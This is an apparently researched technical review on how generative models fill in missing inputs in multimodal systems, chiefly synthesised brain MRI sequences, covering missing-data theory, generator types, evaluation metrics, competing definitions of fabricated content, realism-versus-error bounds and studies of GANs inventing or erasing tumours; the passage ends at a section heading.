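# Bias and fabricated content when generative models reconstruct missing inputs in multimodal systems

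## Missing modalities and the models that fill them in

A multimodal system is a computer model that combines several kinds of input, called modalities, about the same case, such as scans with clinical notes or video with sound. Programs that outline brain tumours are a much-studied example. Most of them take four magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) sequences, which are scans of the same head at different scanner settings. Each sequence counts as a modality. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *No Modality Left Behind* what each one contributes. A T1-weighted scan shows anatomy, a T2-weighted scan shows swelling and the edges of a lesion, and FLAIR (fluid-attenuated inversion recovery) shows where a tumour has infiltrated nearby tissue. The fourth sequence is another T1-weighted scan, taken after an injection of the contrast agent gadolinium. Tissue appears brighter on it, or "enhances",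 where the tumour has damaged the barrier between blood and brain.

If a patient has kidney disease and cannot safely receive gadolinium, the hospital may have only three MRI sequences for software designed to use four. Many such programs depend critically on the full set, according to *BraTS orchestrator* (2025), which describes a toolkit of algorithms from the BraTS brain tumour competitions. Another model can generate the missing scan from the other three, and Li, Conte and colleagues set up a contest for this task, BraSyn, described in *The Brain Tumor Segmentation (BraTS) Challenge 2023*. The organisers hide one randomly chosen sequence from each test case, the entrants' programs synthesise it, and a standard tumour-outlining program then runs on the completed set.

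Researchers call the absent contrast scan a missing modality and its synthetic replacement a reconstruction, or imputation. The model that produces the replacement is the generator, and the tumour program that receives it is the downstream model. The reconstruction is an estimate rather than an observation. It may be close to the truth, but it may also contain realistic details that are false for this patient, and it may be wrong more often for some groups of patients than for others.

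### Why modalities go missing

Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2026) write in *Predicting brain tumour enhancement from non-contrast MRI with artificial intelligence* that doctors withhold contrast because of allergy, kidney impairment or a patient's refusal, and that they try to spare children repeated doses. Other sequences are missing because time is short or the patient moves in the scanner; Li and colleagues note that FLAIR and plain T1 scans are often absent from routine examinations. Outside medicine, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Multimodal Learning with Missing Modality*, list failed sensors, cost, privacy and lost data as causes. One of their examples is NASA's Ingenuity helicopter. Its inclinometer failed in the temperature swings of Mars, and engineers had to patch the navigation software to work without it.

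Why data are missing matters as much as the fact that they are missing. Statisticians use "missingness" to mean the pattern of which data are absent and for whom, and they follow Donald Rubin in distinguishing three kinds. Fan (2025) defines these formally in *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation*, using X for the complete data and M for the record of which entries are present.

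- Data are missing completely at random if P(M | X) = P(M), so that absence has nothing to do with the case. A file that a network fault corrupts is an example. The loss shrinks the dataset but leaves a fair sample.
- Data are missing at random if P(M | X) = P(M | X_obs), so that absence depends only on things in the record. If children receive contrast less often, the record gives their age, and absence has no further link to what the scan would have shown, the gap is of this kind. (The name misleads, since the chance of a gap does differ from person to person.)
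- Data are missing not at random if absence depends on the unseen values themselves. Fan's example is a weight survey that heavier people tend to decline. In the MRI ward it might be a patient with an aggressive tumour who is too ill to lie still for the last scan, when the record does not say how ill.

Fan regards the assumption that data are missing completely at random as strong and often unrealistic. The BraSyn organisers create this kind of missingness when they delete a sequence at random. Patients who go without contrast in practice are not a random sample. *Simulating dynamic tumor contrast enhancement in breast MRI using conditional generative adversarial networks* mentions pregnant women, patients with kidney problems, those who decline contrast and those at high risk of an allergic reaction. A generator's test score therefore comes from patients who have a real scan to compare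 with its output, which the patients who need the generator lack.

### From dropping the case to generating the data

Dropping incomplete cases is the crudest way to handle missing modalities. It discards the partial information in those cases, and Qian, Joshi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Utility of Deep Learning to Address Missing Modalities from Multi-Modal Medical Imaging* that it reduces a study's statistical power and can skew its results when the gaps are not random. Clinicians don't have this option, because a patient with incomplete data still needs an answer.

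Filling the gap with zeros keeps the case in the dataset. A zero input contributes nothing to the next layer of a neural network, which Fan considers an advantage, and a radiologist won't mistake a blank image for the patient's scan. However, some researchers have found that zeros lower performance. Filling with the average of the training cases preserves the overall mean but understates how much cases vary. Simple filling can be enough when the only goal is prediction. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) cites a result by Josse and colleagues that simple filling, followed by a flexible enough model, gives consistent predictions, which roughly means that they approach the best possible ones as data accumulate.

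Some models are designed to work with missing modalities. Developers can remove modalities at random during training so that the model learns to work without them, or set its attention mechanism (the part that weighs inputs against each other) to skip any that are absent. They can also map all modalities into one shared feature space. In knowledge distillation, they train a "teacher" network on complete cases, then train a "student" to match the teacher's outputs and internal features from an incomplete set. Zhu and colleagues compared six families of methods over 15 combinations of MRI sequences and found that distillation performed best, though their own system uses distillation. None of these designs can recover fine detail that only the missing scan would have shown.

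Retrieval fills in the missing modality with data from a similar case, or with an average over several. Wu and colleagues point out that some versions match cases by label, such as the diagnosis. These versions work only in training, because a new patient's diagnosis is what the system has to find. Versions that match on the observed data avoid this problem. The retrieved scan is real but comes from another patient, and tumours differ so much between patients that Zhu and colleagues consider retrieval largely unsuitable for outlining them.

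The remaining option is to generate the missing data. A model can generate either the missing scan itself or only the internal features that the downstream model would have computed from it. Wu and colleagues describe an early example of the feature approach, Hoffman and colleagues' 2016 "hallucination network", which predicts the features of a missing depth image from a colour photograph. At the time, "hallucination" was simply the name of the technique. Features are easier to generate than images, but a person cannot spot errors by looking at them.

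Of the 61 medical imaging studies that Qian and colleagues reviewed, 29 synthesised images, 20 used a shared feature space and 12 transferred knowledge between models. *Multimodal Data Integration for Precision Oncology* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off in which imputation may add noise, and so can hurt predictions as well as help them, while methods that avoid imputation overlook correlations between modalities.

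### What a generator estimates

Many different contrast scans are compatible with the same three observed sequences. A full answer would therefore be a probability for each of them, the distribution p(missing | observed), which statisticians call the posterior. Bayes' rule breaks it into two factors:

p(missing | observed) ∝ p(observed | missing) × p(missing)

The last factor is the prior, which is how common each possible scan is before anyone looks at the current patient. Most neural generators don't compute the two factors separately. They learn the posterior from pairs of observed and missing scans, so their implicit prior depends on the patients in the training data.

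Take a single spot that is either bright (1) or dark (0) on the contrast scan, and suppose 20% of such spots in the training data are bright. The patient's T2 scan has a faint smudge there. Smudges accompany 80% of bright spots and 30% of dark ones. The posterior probability that the spot is bright is then

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.16 / 0.40 = 0.4

Even a generator that estimates this number exactly must choose what to draw, and that choice changes the errors. The table shows the errors for 100 patients with the same smudge, 40 of whom actually have a bright spot.

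| What the generator paints | Appearance | Mean squared error | Bright spots invented | Bright spots erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean (the average of all possibilities) | Always grey, 0.4 | 0.24 | None outright | None outright |
| Posterior sample (one possibility, drawn at random) | Bright in 40% of draws | 0.48 | 24 | 24 |
| Most probable value | Always dark | 0.40 | 0 | 40 |

The posterior mean has the lowest squared error that any method can achieve, yet it shows a grey that no real scan contains. Across a whole image, this averaging looks like blur. In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) showed this with noisy pictures of handwritten digits, mixed with some blank squares. The posterior mean was blurry, and the most-probable rule returned more blanks as the noise rose. They also proved that, for any measure of accuracy, a method near the limit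 of what is achievable can become more accurate only by making its output easier to tell from real images. Posterior sampling is at the realistic end of this tradeoff, and its squared error is always exactly twice the minimum, as *Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow* (2024), a paper on restoring degraded photographs, notes. Both papers concern damaged images, but the mathematics also applies to missing scans because it requires only that the observation leave the original undetermined, as it does when a scan is missing.

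Ruffle and colleagues trained networks on 9,980 brain studies to mark enhancing tumour from the other three sequences, without generating the contrast scan itself. On 1,109 further studies, the best network detected enhancement in 91.5% of the cases that had it and correctly ruled it out in 74.4% of those that did not. The three sequences therefore provide a good deal of information about the contrast scan, but they do not settle whether enhancement is present in a substantial minority of patients.

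### How the main kinds of generator work

The simplest models are regression networks, which take the observed scans and output a guess at the missing one. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the pixel-by-pixel difference between its output and the true scan. When the penalty is squared difference, the best possible output is the posterior mean. Networks trained this way therefore average out whatever the inputs don't determine, including random scanner noise.

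A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which synthesises the missing scan, and a discriminator, which classifies scans as real or synthetic. The two networks train together, so the generator improves by producing scans that the discriminator misclassifies as real. This rewards realistic scans but doesn't ensure that they match the patient, so developers usually add a penalty on pixel differences or show the discriminator the observed scans as well. A variant called CycleGAN can be trained without paired scans of the same person. *From Structure to Function and Back Again* lists the known weaknesses of GANs as unstable training, limited diversity and mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a narrow range of outputs.

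A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which compresses the input into a short numerical code, and a decoder, which expands a code into an image. The encoder outputs a range of plausible codes instead of a single one, and training balances accurate decoding against keeping the codes close to a standard bell curve. To fill in a missing modality, the system encodes the modalities it has, draws a code from the resulting range and decodes it into the missing one. Zhu and colleagues say that scans generated by GANs and VAEs often lack clinical realism and anatomical fidelity.

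A diffusion model reconstructs a scan by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In training, noise ε is mixed into a real scan x₀ over many steps, typically a thousand or more, according to x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε. The factor ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so the last step is almost pure noise. A network learns to reverse this process, with the observed modalities as additional input. Different noise yields a different scan, so a well-trained diffusion model performs posterior sampling. In *Regression is all you need for medical image translation*, Rassmann, Kügler and colleagues (2025) converted a diffusion model into a regression network in two ways, by averaging many samples and by keeping only the model's first prediction. On four datasets of brain and pelvic scans, with the target modality wholly withheld, they found no systematic advantage for full diffusion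 sampling, and much of its extra realism was imitation scanner noise.

Foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as chatbots that also accept images, can be prompted to fill in a missing modality without being trained on the incomplete dataset. The user supplies the available modalities and asks for the missing one, for example a written description to go with a product photograph. The prior then reflects what was common in the developer's training data, which the user can rarely inspect. Fan includes language models among imputation methods, while Wu and colleagues mostly treat multimodal language models as systems that work despite missing modalities, not as sources of the missing data.

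### The standard scores

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the squared error between a generated image and the real one on a logarithmic scale, relative to the range of pixel values, and higher values mean less error. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and local structure of the same two images, and equals 1 when they are identical. Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones, using features from a standard image classifier, and lower values mean the sets are more alike. Dice is twice the overlap between a predicted region and the true one, divided by the sum of their sizes, and ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and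 guessing gives 0.5.

*Similarity and quality metrics for MR image-to-image translation* (Dohmen, Klemens and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which 84% of MRI synthesis studies reported SSIM and 61% reported PSNR, although both metrics penalise blur too little and agree poorly with human perception. FID measures realism, but as Blau and Michaeli observe, a program could achieve perfect realism by returning real images unrelated to the case. BraSyn combines SSIM inside and outside the tumour with Dice for three parts of the tumour.

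### Where a reconstruction goes

The consequences of an error depend on who or what receives the reconstruction. If a radiologist reads it, false detail can lead to a wrong diagnosis, as Rassmann and colleagues warn. The radiologist can at least compare it with the real sequences if somebody has labelled it as synthetic.

If a synthetic scan goes to a downstream model, often nobody looks at it. A program that measures tumours processes it exactly as it would a real one. Blur that would irritate a human reader may do no harm, but a small false bright spot can change the measured tumour volume.

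Reconstructions also serve as training data. *Simulating dynamic tumor contrast enhancement*, for instance, reports experiments that add synthetic contrast scans to the training set of a program for outlining breast tumours. The new model then learns the errors in the reconstructions, which can affect later patients, including those whose own scans are complete. Random errors may partly cancel out over many training cases, but errors in a consistent direction will not.

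### What "bias" means

The literature uses "bias" in several unrelated senses. In *Unbiased Missing-modality Multimodal Learning*, presented at ICCV 2025, Dai, Li and colleagues mean uneven quality between modalities, since generators produce text from video more reliably than video from text. In *Generating with Fairness*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) mean unequal exposure. Their system, MoDiCF, is meant to stop online recommenders from neglecting products that lack a photograph or a description. Neither sense concerns demographic groups, although the titles may suggest otherwise. Statisticians use "bias" to mean systematic error, which does not average out. The sense that matters to a patient is the ordinary one, the unequal treatment of people.

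Systematic error can cause unequal treatment. In the smudge example, 20% of spots might be bright in one group of patients that is scarce in the training data, where the overall figure is 5%. For a patient in this group with a smudge, the generator would put the probability of a bright spot at about 12% instead of 40%. With posterior sampling, it would erase about 35 real bright spots per 100 such patients, compared with 24 for a generator with the right prior. If the group is small, the average score over all patients will barely change.

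## What counts as fabricated content, and why realistic reconstructions contain it

Researchers agree that a generator has fabricated content if it draws a tumour in the scan of a patient who has none, and most papers call this a hallucination. They disagree about whether an erased tumour counts, whether a false detail has to look convincing, and whether an error has to recur from run to run. A hospital that reads "few hallucinations" in a product's documentation therefore can't tell whether the count included erased tumours.

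Most of the definitions below come from work on denoising, sharpening or completing images, where some measurement of the target image exists. Most of them also apply when an entire modality is missing, but a few change meaning in that case.

### Competing definitions

One of the narrowest definitions comes from nuclear medicine, in which scanners such as PET (positron emission tomography) map a radioactive tracer in the body. In *DREAM*, Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2025) count as fabricated only abnormalities or artefacts that look realistic but prove false against a reference scan. They class erased lesions and uniform shifts in brightness as general errors or biases. They chose this definition because programs in their field mostly improve an existing image, rarely invent a whole organ, and cause harm through small, convincing spots. However, they don't apply it strictly. One of their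 illustrations is a denoised heart scan with "false negative perfusion", which most naturally means that the program showed normal blood flow where there was a real defect.

*Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (Alshahrani and Behzad, 2026) defines hallucination much more broadly, including missed findings, findings on the wrong side of the body and invented measurements in written reports. Its formal definition requires only that the output be coherent and lack support in the image or the patient's clinical context.

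*Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, defines a hallucination as a plausible error, which may be "impactful" or "benign" for the task at hand. The researchers compare two flawed CT scans. One has streaks caused by the scanner's limited tilt. These are harmful, but they count as an ordinary artefact because any radiologist recognises them. The other came from a network that sharpened a coarse scan and added two loops of bowel and some plaque-like features, which could be identified as false only by comparison with the full scan. The researchers accept that, under this definition, whether an error counts as a hallucination depends on the user, since an error that fools a patient may be obvious to a doctor. They also warn that a device with fewer serious errors can still lead to worse outcomes if its errors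 are believable, because clinicians' usual ways of catching artefacts miss them.

In *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates*, Jin, Tian and colleagues (2026) study diffusion models that restore damaged images. They count content as fabricated if the procedure introduced or amplified it, it looks meaningful rather than random, and it departs from the true image without justification in the measurement. They do not count blur or missing texture. They distinguish visible artefacts (Type I) from details that look fine until compared with the true image (Type II), such as part of a pair of glasses on a deblurred face.

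Two further definitions are mathematical. Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, split an image into a part that the measurements determine stably and a "null" part that they do not, which the reconstruction method must fill from its prior. They define hallucinations as false structures that arise when the method fills the null part incorrectly. This split is of little use when a whole modality is missing. If a patient's four MRI sequences are treated as one object and the scanner recorded only three, the fourth lies entirely in the null part, however accurate its reconstruction is.

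Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, say that a method hallucinates a detail if adding the detail to the true image produces another realistic image, and every reconstruction the method returns lies close to this false image and away from the true one. The detail can also be something removed from the true image, such as a tumour. They add that the boundary depends on the application and that hallucination is "a fuzzy concept itself".

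### Four hard cases

The table applies five of these definitions to cases where they give different verdicts. Some verdicts are explicit in the sources, and the rest are inferred from the definitions' wording.

| Definition | Tumour replaced by normal tissue | Uniform shift in brightness | Correct guess without support in the input | False sample labelled as one possibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
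| Xia and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes |
| Alshahrani and Behzad | Yes | Unclear | Yes, read literally | Yes |
| Granstedt and colleagues | Yes, if believable | Yes, if nobody notices | No | Depends on whether the user is misled |
| Jin and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Iagaru and colleagues | Yes | Depends on the distance measure | No | Only if all the samples share the falsehood |

The dispute over the erased tumour matters much less when a whole modality is missing. A denoising program starts from an image in which the tumour is faintly present, so deleting a tumour and adding one are different operations. A program that synthesises a contrast scan generates every voxel (the three-dimensional version of a pixel), so it has no tumour to delete. If it puts healthy tissue where the tumour should be, that tissue is as much invented as a false tumour would be.

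*The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) traces both false additions and false deletions in image reconstruction to one mechanism. Training can push a network to recover two different images that the measurements barely distinguish. The network is then bound to be unreliable at telling them apart, and its error looks like an addition or a deletion depending on which image was true. In one test, a network trained on pictures of ellipses washed out a bird with a logo, a detail absent from its training images.

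The term "fabricated content" is best reserved for realistic detail that is false in the case being reconstructed, and "omission" for a real feature that the reconstruction leaves out or covers with normal-looking content. The distinction is useful because a false tumour can lead to a needless biopsy, while an erased tumour can go untreated. A generator may also make one of these errors far more often than the other.

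A uniform shift in brightness adds no false structure, and a radiologist tracing the outline of a lesion may be unaffected by it. In PET, however, brightness measures tracer uptake, so if a synthetic scan is 20% too bright, a program that reads uptake from it will report values 20% too high everywhere. This can harm a patient as surely as a false lesion can, but it is ordinary systematic error, and a comparison of average intensities would reveal it.

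It is harder to decide whether a correct guess counts as fabricated. In the earlier smudge example, a posterior sampler adds 40 bright spots per 100 patients on average, of which 16 are right and 24 are wrong, and it had the same evidence for all 40. A definition based on truth separates the 16 from the 24, which is what someone scoring the generator against real scans needs. A doctor with a single reconstruction and no real scan can't separate them, and is better served by knowing that each spot had only a 40% chance of being real given the evidence.

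A label changes what the image asserts. "This patient's scan could look like this" may be true even when the tumour in the picture is not there. The label works only as long as it stays attached and the other possibilities are available, and a downstream model that receives one draw as a plain array of numbers has neither. (A chatbot that describes an image it was never given is a separate phenomenon, known as a mirage.)

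### Systematic and arbitrary errors

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, distinguish arbitrary errors from consistent ones. They studied language models that answer written questions, not models that reconstruct a missing modality. They call a wrong answer a "confabulation" if it depends on something irrelevant, such as the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. When they asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right mutation and sometimes a neighbouring one, under identical instructions. Consistent errors include misconceptions learned from the training data, and they consider it unhelpful to call both kinds of error hallucination. Iagaru and colleagues' definition for images is nearly the opposite, because it requires all of a method's reconstructions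 to share the false detail.

Both arbitrary and systematic errors occur in the smudge example. A posterior sampler with the right prior produces a bright spot for the same patient in about four runs in ten, so its errors are arbitrary. A generator that always picks the most probable value erases the spot on every run, so its error is systematic. Repeated runs reveal only the arbitrary error. Farquhar and colleagues say that their detection method, which compares several answers to one question, does not help when the output is systematically wrong.

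Many errors will be partly arbitrary and partly systematic. An example is the earlier generator whose prior made bright spots too rare in a group with few patients. Each draw is arbitrary, but the rate of bright spots is consistently too low. The runs also agree with each other more than they should, so a user who checks for disagreement will be too confident.

Even a network with no random step can produce arbitrary detail. Xia and colleagues point out that many different networks can fit the same training data about equally well, so a second training run might yield a network with different false details. Scanner noise can also supply the randomness. When Gottschling and colleagues added random noise to an image, an MRI reconstruction network introduced a false dark area. They had picked the worst of 100 noise patterns, but a single pattern not selected this way had a similar effect.

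### The price of realism

Better generators might be expected to make all these errors rarer. They can, up to a point, but Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, prove that realism itself has a cost. Let X be the missing scan, Y the observed data, X̂ the reconstruction and d the number of voxels. They measure uncertainty by entropy power:

N(X | Y) = (1 / 2πe) · exp( (2/d) · h(X | Y) )

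Here h is the differential entropy, which grows as a distribution spreads out. For a single number with a bell-curve (Gaussian) distribution, entropy power equals the variance. N(X | Y), called the inherent uncertainty of the problem, describes how much the observed data leave undetermined, regardless of the reconstruction method.

Realism is defined strictly here, with P as the divergence between the distribution of reconstructions and the true posterior for each observation, averaged over observations. At P = 0, the generator samples perfectly from the posterior. A program that returned real scans of unrelated people would pass Blau and Michaeli's looser test but fail this one, unless the observed data gave no information about the missing scan.

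Let U(P) be the smallest entropy power that the error X̂ − X can have, given Y, for a generator whose divergence is at most P. With a particular divergence (Rényi's, of order ½), the bounds are

η(P) · N(X | Y) ≤ U(P) ≤ η(P) · N(X_G | Y)

where X_G is a Gaussian variable with the same covariance as X, and

η(P) = 2e^(2P/d) − √( (2e^(2P/d) − 1)² − 1 ).

The factor η equals 2 at perfect realism and falls towards 1 as the demand for realism is dropped.

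The factor of 2 arises because the error is the difference between two independent draws from the same distribution. Given Y, a perfect posterior sampler draws X̂ from the same distribution as the real X, and the two are independent because the generator has no information about the patient beyond Y. By the entropy power inequality, the entropy power of a sum of independent variables is at least the sum of their entropy powers. This also holds for a difference, since flipping a variable's sign doesn't change its entropy power. The error's entropy power is therefore at least N(X | Y) + N(X | Y) = 2N(X | Y), with equality for Gaussian data.

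The formula depends on P only through P/d, so η rises with the number of voxels d when the total divergence P is fixed. With P = 1, η is 1.04 for a single voxel, 1.75 for 100 voxels and 1.97 for 10,000. For a scan with millions of voxels and the same total divergence, η is close to its maximum of 2.

Cohen and colleagues checked the pattern on photographs by enlarging shrunken images fourfold and by filling in missing regions. No method they tried combined high realism with low uncertainty. They couldn't compute the entropy of whole images reliably, so the main plots use an upper bound that treats the errors as Gaussian. None of the experiments involved a missing modality.

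### A Gaussian example

Suppose X is a number with mean 0 and variance 1, and Y is X plus independent noise of variance 1. The best estimate of X is the posterior mean, Y/2. If Y is 2, the posterior mean is 1, and the true value is spread around it with variance 0.5. A generator that outputs the posterior mean therefore has an error variance of 0.5. A posterior sampler adds random noise with variance 0.5 to the same estimate, so its error variance is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0.

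In general, with noise of variance σ², the posterior mean has error variance σ²/(1 + σ²), and a posterior sample has twice that.

| Noise variance | Share of X's variance that Y explains | Error variance, posterior mean | Error variance, posterior sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Without limit | 0% | 1 | 2 |

For comparison, a program that ignores the patient and always answers 0, the population average, has an error variance of 1. The posterior mean is never worse than this, but the posterior sample is worse whenever Y explains less than half of the variance. In the last row, the sample is a random draw from the population, in effect another person's value, so its error variance is 2, the average squared difference between two randomly chosen people.

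A sampler can give up some realism to reduce error. If it adds noise with half the proper standard deviation, its error variance at σ² = 1 is 0.625 instead of 1.0, so it keeps part of the realism with a quarter of the extra error variance. However, its outputs vary too little to reflect how uncertain the answer is.

### What follows for a missing modality

Like the perception-distortion tradeoff, the theorem covers a wholly absent modality, because it needs only that the generator see nothing of X except through Y. The argument that realistic reconstructions will then contain fabricated detail has four steps:

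1. The observed modalities leave part of the missing one undetermined.
2. Processing cannot add information about this patient, so the generator fills the undetermined part from its prior.
3. A realistic scan must show something definite there.
4. What it shows is an independent guess, which carries at least twice the inherent uncertainty.

How much the observed data leave undetermined varies greatly between pairs of modalities. If they nearly fix the missing scan, doubling the small remaining uncertainty still leaves it small, and a realistic reconstruction can be a good one. Granstedt and colleagues write that a unique mapping between two kinds of image may be learnable with sufficient and relevant training data. But they say hallucinations "must be expected" when generating CT from PET, because the physics of the two scanners differs vastly, and they advise against using generative models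 for this task. Ruffle and colleagues' results suggest that MRI sequences of the same head fall somewhere between these two cases.

Processing adds no information about the patient, by a standard theorem called the data processing inequality. The prior is still useful because most of what a generator learns about heads is true of almost every head, so filling a gap with it will usually be right. This approach fails on features that are rare or absent in the training data, which are often what the doctor ordered the scan to find.

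A developer could also give up realism and use the posterior mean, which avoids the factor of two, but a blurred image can mislead too. In the smudge example, the posterior mean is a uniform grey of 0.4 for all 100 patients. A downstream program that labels anything above 0.5 a bright spot will miss all 40 real ones. A human reader who doesn't know that grey means "uncertain" may likewise take a smooth area for healthy tissue.

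The last step is the weakest when people use it to predict false tumours. The theorem bounds a kind of average over the whole image, so it can't show which details are false or whether any of them matters. A perfectly realistic MRI scan needs realistic scanner noise, which can't be predicted from any observed sequence, so most of what a generator fabricates to achieve realism might be harmless grain. Rassmann and colleagues found much the same with diffusion models.

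Entropy power can also hide large uncertainty in some directions when a few others are nearly certain. For independent Gaussian voxels it is the geometric mean of their variances, so two voxels with posterior variances of 0.01 and 1 have an entropy power of only 0.1, although the ordinary average of the variances is about 0.5. The proof of the curve between the two endpoints also has a gap, because it replaces the real distributions with Gaussian ones in both the realism constraint and the error, and the paper gives no separate justification for this when the data are not Gaussian. The factor of two at perfect realism doesn't depend on that step, and neither problem affects the doubling of squared error under posterior sampling.

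The result is therefore good reason to expect that a realistic reconstruction of a weakly related modality will be wrong in many details. It does not show how often false lesions appear, and measuring that requires comparing reconstructions with real scans.

### Theory since 2024

Iagaru and colleagues reach a related limit without using probabilities. They consider the feasible set, meaning all realistic images that could have produced the observed data, and its diameter, the distance between the two members that differ most. Suppose one feasible contrast scan has a tumour and another doesn't. Any single reconstruction must be at least half the distance between them from one of the two, and that one may be the patient's. They use this kind of reasoning to prove that a method will hallucinate for some true image if its outputs are realistic, fit the observed data and cluster tightly. The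 false detail can have any size below half the diameter. They also show that a method whose outputs are realistic and fit the data can't hallucinate a detail larger than the diameter.

They describe the unavoidable details as small, but this means small relative to the diameter of the feasible set. When the missing modality is only weakly related to the observed ones, that set can include both scans with a tumour and scans without one, and half its diameter may be large enough to matter clinically.

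The limit applies to older reconstruction methods as well as to diffusion models, so the cause is the missing information rather than any particular generator. This complements the result of Cohen and colleagues. Their theorem doesn't cover a blurred average, because it isn't a realistic image, or a method that returns widely differing samples, because its outputs don't cluster. Training with added noise doesn't prevent hallucination, since a method that is too stable also hallucinates.

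The experiments cover handwritten digits, accelerated MRI and satellite images, and none involves a missing modality. However, the algorithm for estimating diameters can work from matched pairs of images, such as paired MRI sequences, without a formula that links them.

Actual generators may do worse than these limits require. Jin and colleagues examined diffusion solvers that alternate between a step towards what the prior considers likely and a correction towards the measurement. They argue that false content can enter at the prior step, before the correction acts. They made only that step less sensitive to small disturbances and tested the result on photographs of faces with a large square missing. Readers who could see the true face judged the new version more faithful in 91% of the cases where they expressed a preference, so some of the fabrication was avoidable. However, these solvers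 correct the output against measured pixels of the same photograph, and a wholly missing modality has no measurements to correct against.

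## Invented and erased findings in synthesised medical scans

A generator can also erase a tumour plainly visible in the scan it receives. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, showed this early and clearly by training networks to turn FLAIR scans of the head into T1-weighted ones. FLAIR shows tumours well, so their result came from the training objective rather than from missing information. In this experiment and all the others below, the generator received no part of the scan it had to produce.

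### How a training set adds or removes a tumour

The strongest effect appeared in CycleGAN, the type of GAN that can learn from unpaired scans. Its discriminator D learns by maximising

E_b[log D(b)] + E_a[log(1 − D(f(a)))]

where b is a real T1 scan, a is a FLAIR scan, f(a) is the synthetic T1 scan that the generator makes from it, and D(x) is the estimated probability that x is real. The generator learns to make D(f(a)) high. Nothing in this expression compares f(a) with the same patient's real T1 scan. The generator does best when its outputs, taken together, look like a sample from the target collection of T1 scans, which is why researchers call this distribution matching.

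If half of the source FLAIR scans show a tumour but none of the target T1 scans do, any synthetic T1 scan with a tumour is easy to classify as synthetic, so the generator lowers its loss by replacing tumours with healthy tissue. More generally, if a share s of the source scans and a share q of the target scans contain tumours, the generator must add or remove a tumour in at least |s − q| of cases to match the target distribution perfectly. When s is 50% and q is 0, it must remove every tumour. Equal shares eliminate this pressure, but the generator can still erase one patient's tumour and add a false one to another patient's scan without changing the totals.

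CycleGAN partly guards against erased tumours by using a second network to convert the synthetic T1 scan back to FLAIR and penalising any difference from the original. If the tumour is missing from the T1 scan, the second network should be unable to restore it. However, the generator can encode the information needed to reconstruct the original in the synthetic scan without showing a tumour there.

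Cohen, Luck and Honari tested this on 1,700 image slices from a simulated brain tumour dataset, half of them with tumours, and held out 300 for evaluation. They set the share of tumour slices in the target collection to 11 values from 0 to 100%, and trained three models at each value: CycleGAN, a conditional GAN whose discriminator sees the input scan as well as the output, and a regression network that minimised the absolute difference between pixels. For CycleGAN, the FLAIR inputs stayed half healthy throughout. The other two models learned from matched pairs, so the share of tumour slices changed in both the inputs and the targets. A separate classifier then judged whether each synthetic scan contained a tumour.

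As the share of tumour scans in the target collection rose, the classifier labelled more of CycleGAN's scans as having a tumour. CycleGAN removed tumours from sick patients' scans when the share was low and added them to healthy patients' scans when it was high. The classifier's results for the conditional GAN varied less, but the tumours in that model's images still grew as the share rose. The regression network was the most consistent. It failed on tumours only when its training data contained none, and it could translate healthy slices even when trained only on tumour slices, probably because every tumour slice also contains healthy tissue.

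The classifier was right on only 80% of test slices, so its label for any single scan is weak evidence, but random errors would not produce a trend that follows the training mix. The extreme mixes could also occur in real datasets, since a collection of volunteers' scans may contain no tumours and a cancer centre's archive may consist almost entirely of scans with tumours.

The make-up of the training set therefore affects what appears in one person's scan. In a model trained on pairs, it acts as a prior, filling in what the input leaves open. In an unpaired GAN, it can also override what the input shows. Cohen, Luck and Honari recommended that doctors not interpret such images directly, but did not object to using them to train other models.

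### What has changed since 2018

Many developers now tie the output more closely to the individual patient. In *GAN-based synthetic FDG PET images from T1 brain MRI*, Zotova, Pinon and colleagues (2025) trained GANs on matched scans to produce synthetic FDG PET images, which use a radioactive form of glucose to map how much sugar the tissue uses. They added a penalty on the squared difference between the synthetic and the real image, which raised SSIM (a measure of structural similarity) from 0.825 to 0.880 for a plain GAN but barely changed it for CycleGAN.

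Researchers also measure image quality inside tumours separately. Huang, Wei and Zhou (2026), in *Segmentation-Assisted Brain MRI Synthesis*, built a generator that predicts where the tumour is and is trained with an extra penalty for errors inside it. Of the six methods they compared, it had the highest PSNR for synthetic contrast-enhanced scans both over the whole image, at 25.2 dB, and inside the tumour, at only 19.3 dB.

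However, training collections remain unbalanced. The BraTS 2019 collection, for example, has 259 patients with high-grade gliomas (fast-growing brain tumours) and 76 with low-grade ones.

### Synthetic contrast in 335 glioma patients

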